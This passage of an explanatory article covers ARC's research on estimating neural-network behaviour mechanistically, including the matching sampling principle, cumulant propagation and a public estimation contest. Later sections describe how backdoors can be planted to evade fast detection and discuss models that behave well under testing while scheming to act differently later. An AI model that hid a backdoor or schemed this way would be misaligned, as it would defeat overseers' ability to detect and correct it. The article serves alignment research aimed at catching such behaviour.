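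- Rescaling the neurons to put the network in a standard form costs nothing, because it works for any weights.
- Checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of four particular weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size, costs 14 bits.
- In four of the regions, the answer is right if the correct coefficient is the larger one. That costs 4 bits.
- In the two regions where the numbers can be nearly equal, the coefficients have to be nearly equal too. They agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹, which costs 11 bits per region, or 22.

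The total is about 40 bits, with almost nothing left over, because the calculation also predicts the error rate of 1 in 13,000. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimization that went into the network, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. ARC therefore considers the network fully understood. But the match is a judgement, because ARC did not measure the optimization separately.

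Checking region by region soon stops working because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. The explanation would then take far more bits than the weights contain. For a network with 32 weights that finds the second largest of three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to keep the number of bits down. It believes it more or less understands this network but is less sure.

The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 weights and finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do. Some track the largest number so far, leaving out one recent number. But ARC could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy adequately, so it has no complete explanation to score. Readers who took up the challenge found formulas that closely fit the activity of several neurons. ARC asked one of these readers whether the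 description could be used to estimate the accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

For larger networks, even the second term of the score is unclear. For the circuit, the calculation adds up the surprise over all 256 inputs. If an explanation gives each correct output a probability of 99.9999%, the total surprise is less than a thousandth of a bit over 256 inputs, but about 1,550 bits over 2³⁰ inputs. Continuous inputs can't all be listed and added up. Someone has to choose how many inputs to count, and that number determines how much detail the best explanation should contain.

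### What ARC measures now

ARC still uses surprise accounting to define full understanding of a network, which requires an explanation whose total surprise is no greater than the amount of optimization used to select the network. But in January 2026 ARC wrote that it was less focused on full understanding, which it generally expects to be harder than matching sampling, and that for practical purposes it looks at the squared error of an estimate for a given amount of computation.

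Measuring error and computing time does not require choosing a reference class or deciding what counts as a coincidence, and both are more directly relevant to predicting rare failures. The two standards agree in the ten-weight network, because a few operations gave an estimate that would have taken tens of thousands of samples to match.

Surprise accounting seems never to have served as a working benchmark. *Competing with sampling*, which explained ARC's change of direction in 2025, says that ARC had "no particular benchmark" for judging its earlier methods, even though the post on surprise accounting had appeared a year before. ARC's main result since then, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), rests on a comparison with sampling. Short descriptions still matter to ARC as a possible source of advice, but it now judges advice mainly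 by the accuracy of the resulting estimate.

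## Matching the accuracy of sampling from the weights alone

Sampling is a demanding benchmark because it works on every network. After m random runs, its mean squared error is the variance of the output divided by m, whether or not anyone understands what the network does. In 2025 ARC aimed to do at least as well by deduction, using the same amount of computation. With sampling as the standard, researchers can determine by proof or experiment whether a method is good enough for a particular task, which they could not do with the 2022 list of requirements. ARC reports that the change led to its fastest progress since at least 2022.

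### The principle in its first form

ARC calls its conjecture the matching sampling principle (MSP). It concerns an architecture M, meaning the layout of a network without its weights. Once the weights θ are filled in, the network M_θ turns an input x of n random bits into a number. In its first form, the principle claims that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is advice π, at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, for which the following holds at every tolerance ε > 0:

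- G(θ, π, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), that is, within a constant multiple of the time for 1/ε² runs of the network;
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)];
- G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. If ε is 0.01, G may take about as long as 10,000 runs, and its error must be at most 1% of the output's standard deviation. The order of the quantifiers means that a single estimator must work for every possible set of weights, so any information specific to a particular network must come from the advice. The same advice must also work at every tolerance.

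To explain why deduction should be able to match sampling, ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits whose average output is 0.49, although mean propagation predicts 0.5. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the gap is too large to be chance, the no-coincidence principle implies that some structure explains it. Perhaps several gates share inputs. The advice can then describe the resulting correlations, and the estimator doesn't have to run the circuit. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to return 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. Nothing explains the 49% in this case, but the advice can specify that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator can then run all 1,024 cases.

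Suppose the estimator has time for only 512 runs. It counts the outputs it has seen and guesses 1/2 for each of the rest. If the outputs are like coin tosses, its typical error is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. Its relative advantage is larger with either more or fewer runs. Because such cases exist, ARC aims only to match sampling in general. It hopes that a method that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, which have much more structure to exploit.

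### A question the advice cannot anticipate

ARC itself points out a flaw in the first version. The average output is a single number, so the advice can include it and the estimator can copy it.

To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input c, called the context, which is drawn at random and which the advice can't depend on. The estimator receives θ, π, c and ε, and has to estimate the average over x for that particular c. The running time stays the same, and the error condition becomes

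E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

In a game-playing network, for example, c might be the starting position and x the opponent's random moves. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, far too many for short advice to list the answers. Useful advice has to describe something about the network that helps answer most of them.

The bound holds only on average over c, because some contexts may be too hard for the estimator to handle accurately. If c could be any computer program for the network to run, an estimator that was accurate on every c would have to analyse the worst possible program without any advice about it.

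Even so, the principle has surprising consequences. Suppose there are no weights, c is a random program that has to stop after a million steps, and x is the program's input. The principle then implies that a single estimator, with no advice, can approach the right average for every program as the estimator runs longer. Most random programs have little structure, but for the others the estimator would have to find the structure itself. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* states a broader conjecture, that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has access to the process that selected the weights. If so, one could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning from the rules and the strengths of the networks' strategies, without having them play.

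### What counts as mechanistic

Ordinary sampling already meets the time and error conditions on average, so the principle is interesting only because of the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not defined.

As a rough guide, ARC suggests that a method is deductive if it avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, but adds that this is "not entirely correct". The earlier example of averaging the Liouville function λ over the numbers below 2³⁰ shows why. If we compute 10,000 values, dividing their total by 10,000 is induction, while dividing it by 2³⁰ is deduction. This is true whether we picked the numbers at random or by a fixed rule.

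If the values behave like independent coin tosses, the first estimate is typically off by 1% and the second by 0.003%. Nearly all of the second estimate's accuracy comes from the default rather than from the 10,000 values.

ARC's working rule, never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, gives the right answer here. The rule is harder to apply to estimators with constants that their designers fitted to hundreds or thousands of other networks. Such an estimator doesn't need to run the network it is analysing, but it assumes that this network resembles the earlier ones. ARC says that its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide its own research. But because one of the principle's three conditions is a matter of judgement, it's hard for others to say what result would refute it.

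### Following cumulants through a random network

ARC's main result so far is about untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, from May 2026, considers MLPs with n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard starting point for training. The inputs are independent standard normals. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs, given the weights of one network. Most of the theory of wide networks concerns the reverse problem, in which the input is fixed and the weights vary.

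In the MSP's terms, the weights here are the context c, and θ is empty. The estimator needs no advice because there is no trained structure for the advice to describe.

The method is a form of cumulant propagation that tracks cumulants up to some order K without running the network on any input. At the start, every input has variance 1 and all other cumulants are 0. Multiplying by the weights is the easy step, because each result is a weighted sum, whose cumulants can be computed exactly from those of its terms.

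The activation function is harder, because the rules for sums and products do not cover ReLU. The researchers therefore replace ReLU at each neuron with the polynomial that fits it best in average squared error, assuming the neuron's input is normal with the estimated mean and variance. The polynomial comes from the Hermite expansion, which expresses a function as a sum of standard polynomials of increasing degree. A combinatorial formula then gives the cumulants after the activation function in terms of those before it.

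The simplest case shows where the difficulty lies. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The formula then gives

Cov(ReLU(Z₁), ReLU(Z₂)) = ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

In a layer of 256 neurons, the correlation ρ between two different neurons is typically around 1/√256, or 1/16. At that correlation, the first term alone is within 2% of the right answer, and it gets closer as the network gets wider. But the same formula is also needed for each neuron's variance, where ρ = 1. There the first term is 0.25 while the true value is 0.34, and widening the network doesn't reduce that error.

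The method treats cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once separately, by expanding powers of ReLU as well as ReLU itself. When K is odd, it also tracks one extra number, a sum of the next order's cumulants in which the neurons come in pairs. The error analysis led to both changes. With them, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, whereas in a test without them it stopped falling as the width grew.

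Raising K makes the estimate more accurate but requires more computation. At width 256, a full table of covariances has 65,536 entries and a full table of third-order cumulants has nearly 17 million. For orders three and up, the researchers found a compressed form of the largest table that can be kept through every step of the calculation. Using it makes the method about n times faster at large widths without changing the answer.

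### The theorem and the experiments

One run of the network takes about n² operations, and sampling needs 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of ε², so sampling takes on the order of n²/ε² operations in total. The paper proves that the basic method reaches an error of the same order in time O(n²/ε²). The compressed version takes O(n/ε²), faster by a factor of n. For any given depth, the compressed version is therefore faster than sampling once the network is wide enough.

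The theorem has several conditions:

- The error is an average over random weights, so the estimate for an unlucky network may be worse.
- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows, and the constants hidden in the O notation may increase quickly with depth.
- The activation functions are polynomials. ReLU is not one, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the networks in the main experiments, although the researchers expect the proof to extend.
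- The tolerance ε may shrink no faster than some power of 1/n. For the faster version, ε² must also be at most of order 1/n², so there is no proven speed-up when a rough estimate would do.

The theorem doesn't give the required width. To find out, the researchers tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. For each configuration, they averaged the error over five random seeds, using about 17 billion samples to estimate the true averages.

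At width 256 with 4 hidden layers, the best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With 8, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling, improved on random sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. Results for GELU and tanh activations were similar to those for ReLU.

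The method's main weakness is with deep networks. The researchers conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the network's depth and n is its width. If so, going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width raises this bound 512-fold when K is 3. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width, or when a narrow network has to be estimated with ever greater precision.

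The results also measure computation in operations rather than running time, and the counts leave out redundant work that the researchers' code performs but a better implementation could avoid. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware. Operation counts are the fairer measure for testing the principle, but running time would matter to anyone who wanted to use the method.

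ARC compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, and the inductive step would be to update the estimate each time training changes them.

### Products of random factors

ARC had practised on simpler problems first. One was to take k random directions in n-dimensional space and estimate the probability that a random point lies on the positive side of all of them. This is also the probability that every neuron in a one-layer random ReLU network is active. It would be 2⁻ᵏ if the conditions were independent, but directions that lie close together make it larger. For instance, two directions 60 degrees apart give 1/3 instead of 1/4.

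The probability is the average of a product of k factors, each of which is 1 if x satisfies the condition and 0 if it doesn't. The exact product soon becomes too complicated to write down, so ARC multiplies in one factor at a time and replaces the result after each multiplication with the best-fitting low-degree polynomial. Wu calls methods that alternate between an exact step and a simplification "deduction–projection estimators". Cumulant propagation is roughly another example.

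The general rule for simplification in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* is to keep the features of the running product that are most likely to affect the final average and discard the rest. One can calculate which features these are without knowing the remaining factors, because the distribution of those factors is known.

The same approach applies to random 3-SAT formulas. Such a formula has k clauses, each satisfied when at least one of three randomly chosen true-or-false conditions holds, and the task is to count the assignments that satisfy every clause. Each clause rules out one assignment in eight, so if we treat the clauses as independent, we can estimate that a fraction (7/8)ᵏ of assignments satisfy them all. The hard part is correcting this estimate for clauses that share variables.

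For half-spaces (the first problem) and 3-SAT, ARC reports that its methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. Its methods are further behind for permanents of random tables of 0s and 1s. In 2025 ARC listed permanents of random tables of +1s and −1s among its solved problems, but it later noted that these are trivial because the terms in the sum are uncorrelated. ARC also has no general solution for half-spaces whose directions favour some parts of space over others. The existing methods rely on a lot of symmetry, which is plentiful in random problems.

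### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC opened its problem to outsiders through a contest run with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants submit a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and predicts the average activation of every neuron, though only the predictions for the last layer count towards the score.

| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Operations allowed per network | Prizes |
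|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

Both budgets are enough to run the network about 65,000 times. The score, where lower is better, is the mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the budget used, with no further credit for using less than a tenth. Doubling the number of samples halves the error of plain sampling, so its score stays the same over most of the range. This makes the score a fair comparison with sampling that uses the same share of the budget. If a program exceeds the budget, its prediction is replaced by zeros. AIcrowd bases the final ranking on new networks to discourage contestants from tuning their programs to the public ones.

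The organisers allowed any method, including sampling, and encouraged the use of AI models to write the programs. ARC nevertheless "strongly" expected the best algorithms to be mechanistic. Phase 2 offered $80,000 for the three best scores and $20,000 for the best algorithmic contribution, for which Phase 1 had offered $10,000. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour mechanistic ideas over heavy sampling but do not rule out sampling methods based on interesting structural observations.

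### Clever sampling wins at 32 layers

A warm-up round had used networks with 8 layers, and its leading entries appeared to be variants of ARC's third-order cumulant method, with learned networks to correct the estimates. Phase 1 used networks with four times as many layers, and its best methods tended instead to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers then made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance.

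*A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, by the participant skibidi toilet (2026), describes one of the stronger Phase 1 entries. The contest's networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles every activation. The entry can therefore account for the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. It uses 66,048 directions, arranged so evenly over the sphere that they give the exact average of any polynomial up to degree 5. It also calculates the first layer's averages and the second layer's variances exactly from the weights, and adjusts its samples to match.

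After that, the program spends about 94% of its operations running the network on the chosen inputs. It saves some work by dropping neurons that rarely activate and compensating for their absence. On 100 fresh networks, its mean squared error was 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, using 41% of the budget. Plain sampling with the full budget gives about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the entry's score, which also reflects compute used, was roughly six times better. On the same networks, the participant measured an error of 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ for ARC's cumulant method, which used three times the budget. A similar entry, described in skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), scored 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference.

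These programs read the weights mainly to sample more precisely and with less computation. Evenly spaced inputs involve less chance than random ones, but the programs still infer the network's behaviour on all other inputs from its behaviour on those. Under ARC's rule, this is induction, except for the exact corrections in the first two layers.

The best purely analytic entries were some way behind. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a survey written with help from a language model, the participant jamesrahenry (2026) singles out one by Team Puffi. It tracks cumulants up to the third order and adds a compact approximation of the fourth. Its error at the last layer was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method, and it beat the fourth-order version with about 1/200 of the compute. Its contest score was still about two and a half times worse than plain sampling's. The team also fitted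 some of the method's coefficients to 160 public networks, so it is debatable whether the method is fully mechanistic.

It's not clear what the best Phase 1 program did. After AIcrowd rescored the entries, two with implausibly small errors disappeared from the public leaderboard. The new leader had an error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, about a fifth of what the evenly spaced designs achieve, but had not published a method when jamesrahenry wrote in August. Another participant had proved, for an idealised infinitely wide network, that no fixed set of up to 66,048 directions with non-negative weights could improve on the existing design by more than about 0.02%. So if the leading score is genuine, the program probably adapts its samples to each network or uses some other idea. *A technique census of Phase 1*, the first edition of the survey, warns that the published methods are a heavily selected sample.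 One contestant counted 864 submissions with better scores than their own, nearly all of them undocumented.

### Wider networks in Phase 2

An experiment by jamesrahenry also showed the effect of network shape by comparing a simple analytic method with plain sampling at equal compute. Sampling became more accurate at some depth below 24 layers when the width was 64, but needed at least 48 layers when the width was 1,024. The two methods were about even at the Phase 1 shape. The experiment used a small budget of about two samples for each neuron in a layer. The contest's budget is much larger, and sampling improves steadily as the budget grows, while the analytic method's error stays the same unless someone adds higher cumulants.

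One Phase 2 entry did better by combining covariance propagation with sampling. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a program that takes 75% of its prediction from covariance propagation and 25% from about 4,000 samples. Covariance propagation used only 2.4% of the budget and had an error of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. The sampling error was 2.65 times as large, but the two errors were almost uncorrelated, so the combined prediction had 25% less error than covariance propagation alone.

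Covariance propagation does better in this comparison partly because the budget is small. If the sampler's error kept falling in inverse proportion to the number of runs, the full budget would reduce it to about 7 × 10⁻⁷, well below covariance propagation's error. Covariance propagation would still score better, because the scoring rules reward it for using little computation.

Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. A participant wrote in a forum post that the winners would be announced on 15 November, but as of early December neither ARC nor AIcrowd appears to have published a final ranking, so it is not yet known whether the change of shape was enough to put a mechanistic method in first place.

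### What the contest means for the principle

The Phase 1 results do not refute the matching sampling principle. The principle is that a good estimator exists, which could be true even if contestants don't find it in a few months. Its time limit also allows for a constant factor, so a method two and a half times worse than sampling on one size of network could still satisfy it. ARC's theorem is also consistent with the results, because it concerns networks whose width grows while their depth stays fixed.

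The results do count against ARC's more specific expectation that mechanistic methods would win the contest, at least for narrow, deep networks. They also set a higher target for the broader conjecture, which holds that a mechanistic method should be able to match any procedure. At the Phase 1 shape, such a method would now have to match the evenly spaced designs, which are about six times as efficient as plain sampling, and possibly the unexplained entry ahead of them.

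The contest is an easy test in one respect, because its networks are random and an estimator can succeed on them without advice, while the principle mostly concerns networks for which an estimator needs advice. But ARC plans to build its methods for trained networks on those for random ones. If no mechanistic method can match sampling on a random network with 32 layers, ARC will need a different starting point for deep networks.

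## Finding explanations for trained networks

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because the relations it leaves out are mostly small and don't push the estimate in any consistent direction, but training can change that. In the earlier example, X and Y are independent coin tosses, each +1 or −1, and Z = XY. If the next neuron computes ReLU(X + Y + Z − 2), its average output is 0.25, because X + Y + Z is 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. An estimator that tracks only averages and covariances treats the sum as normal with variance 3 and returns about 0.11.

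If the weights on X, Y and Z had random signs, the true average would be 0.25 for half of the sign patterns and 0 for the other half. The estimate of 0.11 would then be nearly right on average, since the overall mean would be 0.125. But if a larger output lowers the training error, gradient descent will favour the signs that give 0.25. It can do the same with thousands of other triples, so that the errors add up instead of cancelling.

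ARC points out that with worst-case weights, the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones, so dropping the high orders may ruin the estimate. Tracking every cumulant is infeasible, since a layer of 1,000 neurons contains about 166 million triples and 41 billion groups of four. The estimator therefore needs advice about which relations among neurons matter.

### An explainer that runs alongside training

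The matching sampling principle says only that good advice exists. ARC has a second version, called "train and explain", which says that an algorithm can find it. Let T be a training algorithm that takes a random seed s, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, and returns the weights T(s). The claim is that each architecture has an estimator G such that, for every T, there is an explaining algorithm A. It takes the same seed, returns the advice A(s), and runs in time O(Time(T)). G has the same time limit as before and must still be mechanistic, and its error must satisfy

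E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), A(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]].

Because A has the seed, it can follow the training run step by step and add to the advice as the weights change. The bound holds on average over seeds and contexts, so the estimate for an unlucky training run may be poor. The original principle is the special case in which T and A both have unlimited time, so T can search for the worst possible weights and A for the most helpful advice.

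If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the total time doubles. ARC considers this a small burden if it avoids a catastrophe. However, the conjecture is stated in O notation, which allows any constant factor, so it could be true even if explaining a network took fifty times as long as training it.

### Why finished weights may not be enough

Inspecting the weights only after training would be simpler, but it might not reveal how the network works, even though the weights fully determine what it does. A program can be *obfuscated*, or rewritten to give the same outputs while hiding how it works. Cryptographers study a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size behave identically, no fast algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Most cryptographers believe this is possible. ARC says that if training produced weights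 like that, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f with yes-or-no outputs.
2. Chance selects an input x* from that distribution. This is the trigger.
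3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives the wrong answer on x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could pick two functions that disagree on one input, and the defender would have no way to tell which was the original. The defender gets a specific input to judge because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can plant backdoors that no fast inspection of the model alone will reveal.

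A defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks, d is roughly comparable to the number of weights. No defender can guarantee a probability above 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or 1/2 if that is larger, since guessing wins half the time. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time. With the same d and ε = one in a thousand, no defender can guarantee winning more than 50.05% of the time.

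The defender's winning method is to learn a new function from a small number of the suspect function's outputs, repeat this several times, and take a majority vote. Most of the new functions are learned without any altered inputs, so the vote usually matches the original function's output. If the vote differs from the suspect function's output on the given input, the defender flags that input.

The result changes when the defender has to be fast. Any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, polynomial-size circuits can't be defended efficiently. The proof of the second claim starts from a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker uses this key to make a "punctured" key that reproduces every output except the one at x*. The attacker then builds f* from the punctured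 key, writes in the opposite answer at x*, and obfuscates the result. f* differs from the original function only at x*, and no fast defender does noticeably better than guessing. A defender who had the original key could compute the correct answer and compare it with the function's output.

This last point is why ARC hopes that watching training will help. A record of training contains information about how a network got its weights, just as the key contains information about how the attacker made f*. But the paper doesn't prove that such a record is enough. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* leaves for future work a game in which the defender sees the attacker's whole computation. Ordinary training is also very unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation. ARC is worried about obfuscation in a looser sense, since trained networks are already hard to read.

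The defence by majority vote probably won't work for the case ARC cares about most, a model that behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. That model's trigger is not random, because it depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is being tested. Learning a new function from scratch could also lead to the same deception for the same reasons.

Christiano and colleagues therefore prefer defences based on how a function computes its answer. Their one good example is for decision trees, which check the input's bits one at a time. A leaf k checks deep receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of random inputs, so a backdoor that changes the output on at most a small fraction ε of inputs usually has to send its trigger to a deep leaf. For trees of up to 1,000 leaves, a defender can flag any input that reaches a leaf at least 17 checks deep. This defence wins at least 99% of the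 time if the inputs are uniformly random and ε is below 10⁻¹⁰, and it takes no longer than evaluating the tree.

The same idea fails for formulas made of AND and OR gates. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that differs from the original on one input, even though every gate receives each combination of values at least one-eighth of the time. The trigger therefore causes nothing unusual at any single gate, so a defender would have to rewrite the formula or consider several gates together.

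### Training one layer out of two

ARC's first serious attempt to handle trained weights deals with networks that have a random first layer, a very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer. The output is an activation function applied to a weighted sum f(x) of the hidden neurons. Estimating the average output requires the cumulants of f.

ARC's method approximates f by a polynomial in the inputs, written in the Hermite basis. The coefficients of degree d fill a table with d dimensions, so with 100 inputs the table for degree 2 has 10,000 entries and the table for degree 3 has a million. Each cumulant of f is then an infinite sum whose terms each combine several copies of these tables.

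The tables are the advice, and they fit within the permitted length as long as the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator has to match. ARC believes an explainer could learn the tables in parallel with gradient descent, which would make this an instance of "train and explain".

Adding up the infinite sum remains unsolved. Brute force works if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For layers that are merely large, the estimator needs a quick way to identify terms that hardly contribute. ARC described this as work in progress in 2025, and its website listed no post announcing a solution as of mid-November 2026. The finished method is likely to be complicated, so it is also unclear whether it would beat sampling in practice. Extending it to networks with both layers trained, or with more layers, would be a further step.

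### Reading very small networks by hand

The AlgZoo networks that find the second-largest number in a sequence learned all their weights in training. They read one number at a time and update a few neurons after each. The 32-weight network is right 98.5% of the time, and ARC estimated that accuracy about as efficiently as sampling does.

Parts of the 432-weight network are quite readable too. The values of two of its neurons always add up to the largest number so far (or 0, if every number so far has been negative). After the network reads x, the first becomes the sum of their old values, and the second becomes ReLU(x − that sum), which is how much x raised the maximum. If the sequence is 3, 5, 2, the pair goes from (0, 0) to (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0). The other neurons that ARC has deciphered build on this pair to leave one recent entry out of the maximum. This is useful because leaving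 out the largest number gives the second-largest.

Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. The hand-built network has 22 neurons and the trained one has 16, most of which don't correspond to any neuron in the hand-built network. Most of the neurons that ARC has not explained are densely connected to the others. Even the good descriptions are only approximate, and their errors matter more for more complicated neurons.

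ARC still has no adequate estimate of this network's accuracy, and would regard one that matched sampling as a major breakthrough. To rule out lucky guesses, it proposes adding noise to the weights many times and measuring the average error across the noisy versions. The task involves no real-world data, and the network has only 432 weights, far fewer than a language model. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to explain a language model, although ARC regards studying the network by hand as a warm-up for an automatic method.

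### Compressed descriptions as advice

ARC does not know what form advice should take for networks in general. Its best guess in 2026 was some kind of compressed description of the weights. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Any rare property that is easy to state makes a string compressible. If only a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of million-bit strings have such a property, one can identify a string that has it by its place in the list of all such strings, which takes about 100 fewer bits than writing the string out.

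The saving shows that structure is present, but it may not help an estimator, because a program that goes through the list would take far too long. ARC therefore imagines advice as a series of programs, from a short, slow one to longer, faster ones.

A related measure, *sophistication*, separates structure from noise. The sophistication of a string is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. A random string has very high Kolmogorov complexity but almost no sophistication, because it is typical of the set of all strings of its length, which a short program can describe. For a trained network, the advice would describe a distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical sample. The estimator could then treat them much as it now treats random weights, with that distribution in place of the usual one.

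The staff member who presented these ideas called many of them "half-baked" and attributed this to the lack of a fully understood example. ARC suspects a link with watching the network train, because the training procedure is a short description of how the weights arose, but does not claim to understand the link.

### Inputs that come from the world

In all of these problems, the inputs follow a known formula, but the inputs to a deployed chatbot do not. Reasoning about the chatbot's weights can't show how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, so finding out requires looking at real inputs. ARC accepts sampling here because nothing has shaped the world's data to look good to testers. It plans to learn the distribution of inputs from examples and then deduce how the network behaves on it.

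Combining an analysis of a network's weights with example inputs can give a more accurate estimate of its failure rate than running the network on the same examples. Suppose that inputs are normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0, and that analysis of the weights shows that the network fails exactly when the input exceeds 3. The true failure rate is 0.135%. Running the network on 10,000 examples gives a typical error of 0.037 percentage points. Using the examples to estimate the mean, and then calculating the failure rate, gives a typical error of 0.0044 points. Running the network would require about 70 times as many examples to be as accurate.

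The gain depends on knowing that the inputs are normally distributed. If extreme inputs are more common than in a normal distribution, the calculation will be wrong however many examples there are. Real text would need a far richer model, perhaps a generative neural network, which would also need explaining. ARC says it has spent very little time on these questions, though it now sees them as definite technical problems.

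### Deciding what needs an explanation

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda: Finding explanations* (Matolcsi, 2025) is the fullest case against the plan. Matolcsi wrote it after working at ARC for more than a year and leaving because he had become very sceptical. When he was there, the plan was to search automatically for explanations during training, with a fixed computing budget and a score that rewarded good explanations.

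He worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and the full reason lies in American history, so an explainer should accept the pattern as a brute fact. But if it may also accept "the model behaves well whenever we test it" as a brute fact, the explanation is worthless for safety. ARC had no rule for distinguishing patterns that an explainer should accept from those it should explain.

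The explainer also cannot try to explain everything. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity accounts for both. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by most standards, but finding it would require redoing Newton's work, which the model's training never did. A search that pursued such connections could use far more computation than training and exhaust its budget before it reached anything dangerous. ARC's answer was that an explanation only has to cover what the model has learned. Matolcsi doubted that this has a clear meaning, especially for cases like a tiny network that finds the second-largest number.

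An ARC researcher replied that training faces the same choice, between memorizing a fact and finding a general rule, and handles it well. Gradient descent memorizes that "Obama" follows "Barack" and learns general rules about falling fruit just by lowering the error, without being told which to do. A search for explanations that ran parallel to training might divide things the same way. Since a model works out how to deceive rather than memorizing it, the search would have to explain the deception too.

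Matolcsi was not persuaded. He argued that training devotes capacity to whatever improves performance. Scheming, in which a model behaves well to pursue other goals later, need not improve performance, and explaining it need not simplify the overall description. The explainer therefore has to cover scheming reliably while devoting none of its capacity to the countless other features that are equally irrelevant to performance. He saw no way to write a score that would make it do this.

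He had practical objections as well:

- A model that uses a search engine or a Python interpreter succeeds partly because of things outside its weights.
- Some explanations have to refer to goals. We expect food in a shop because its staff are competent and mean to stock the shelves. But "the AI is competent and wants the test results to look good" fits an honest model and a cheating one equally well.
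- The explainer has to be present from the start of training. If a company keeps building on an old base model, ARC might have to ask it to train a new one.

### ARC's revised answer

Another ARC researcher replied in 2025 that a formal framework for explaining neural networks would be valuable even if the larger plan failed, and that brute facts could be dealt with later. After further discussion, the researcher agreed that any realistic application would have to deal with them, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

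ARC's executive director, who returned to the organization in 2026, has since given a bolder answer. ARC no longer accepts any brute facts about pure computation, and lets only facts about the outside world go unexplained. In 2025 it might have treated "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a regularity of chess that needs no explanation. Now it wants to deduce from the rules and the players' networks how much losing a queen lowers the chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than by playing the games out.

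For those facts, the director relies on a preference for simple hypotheses. "Obama follows Barack" is a short statement. "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learner with this preference would not adopt it as a fact about the data. When a model uses tools, the explanation may include learned facts about the environment, such as that a calculator gives correct results. If a model builds another AI system, ARC offers no guarantee about the new system.

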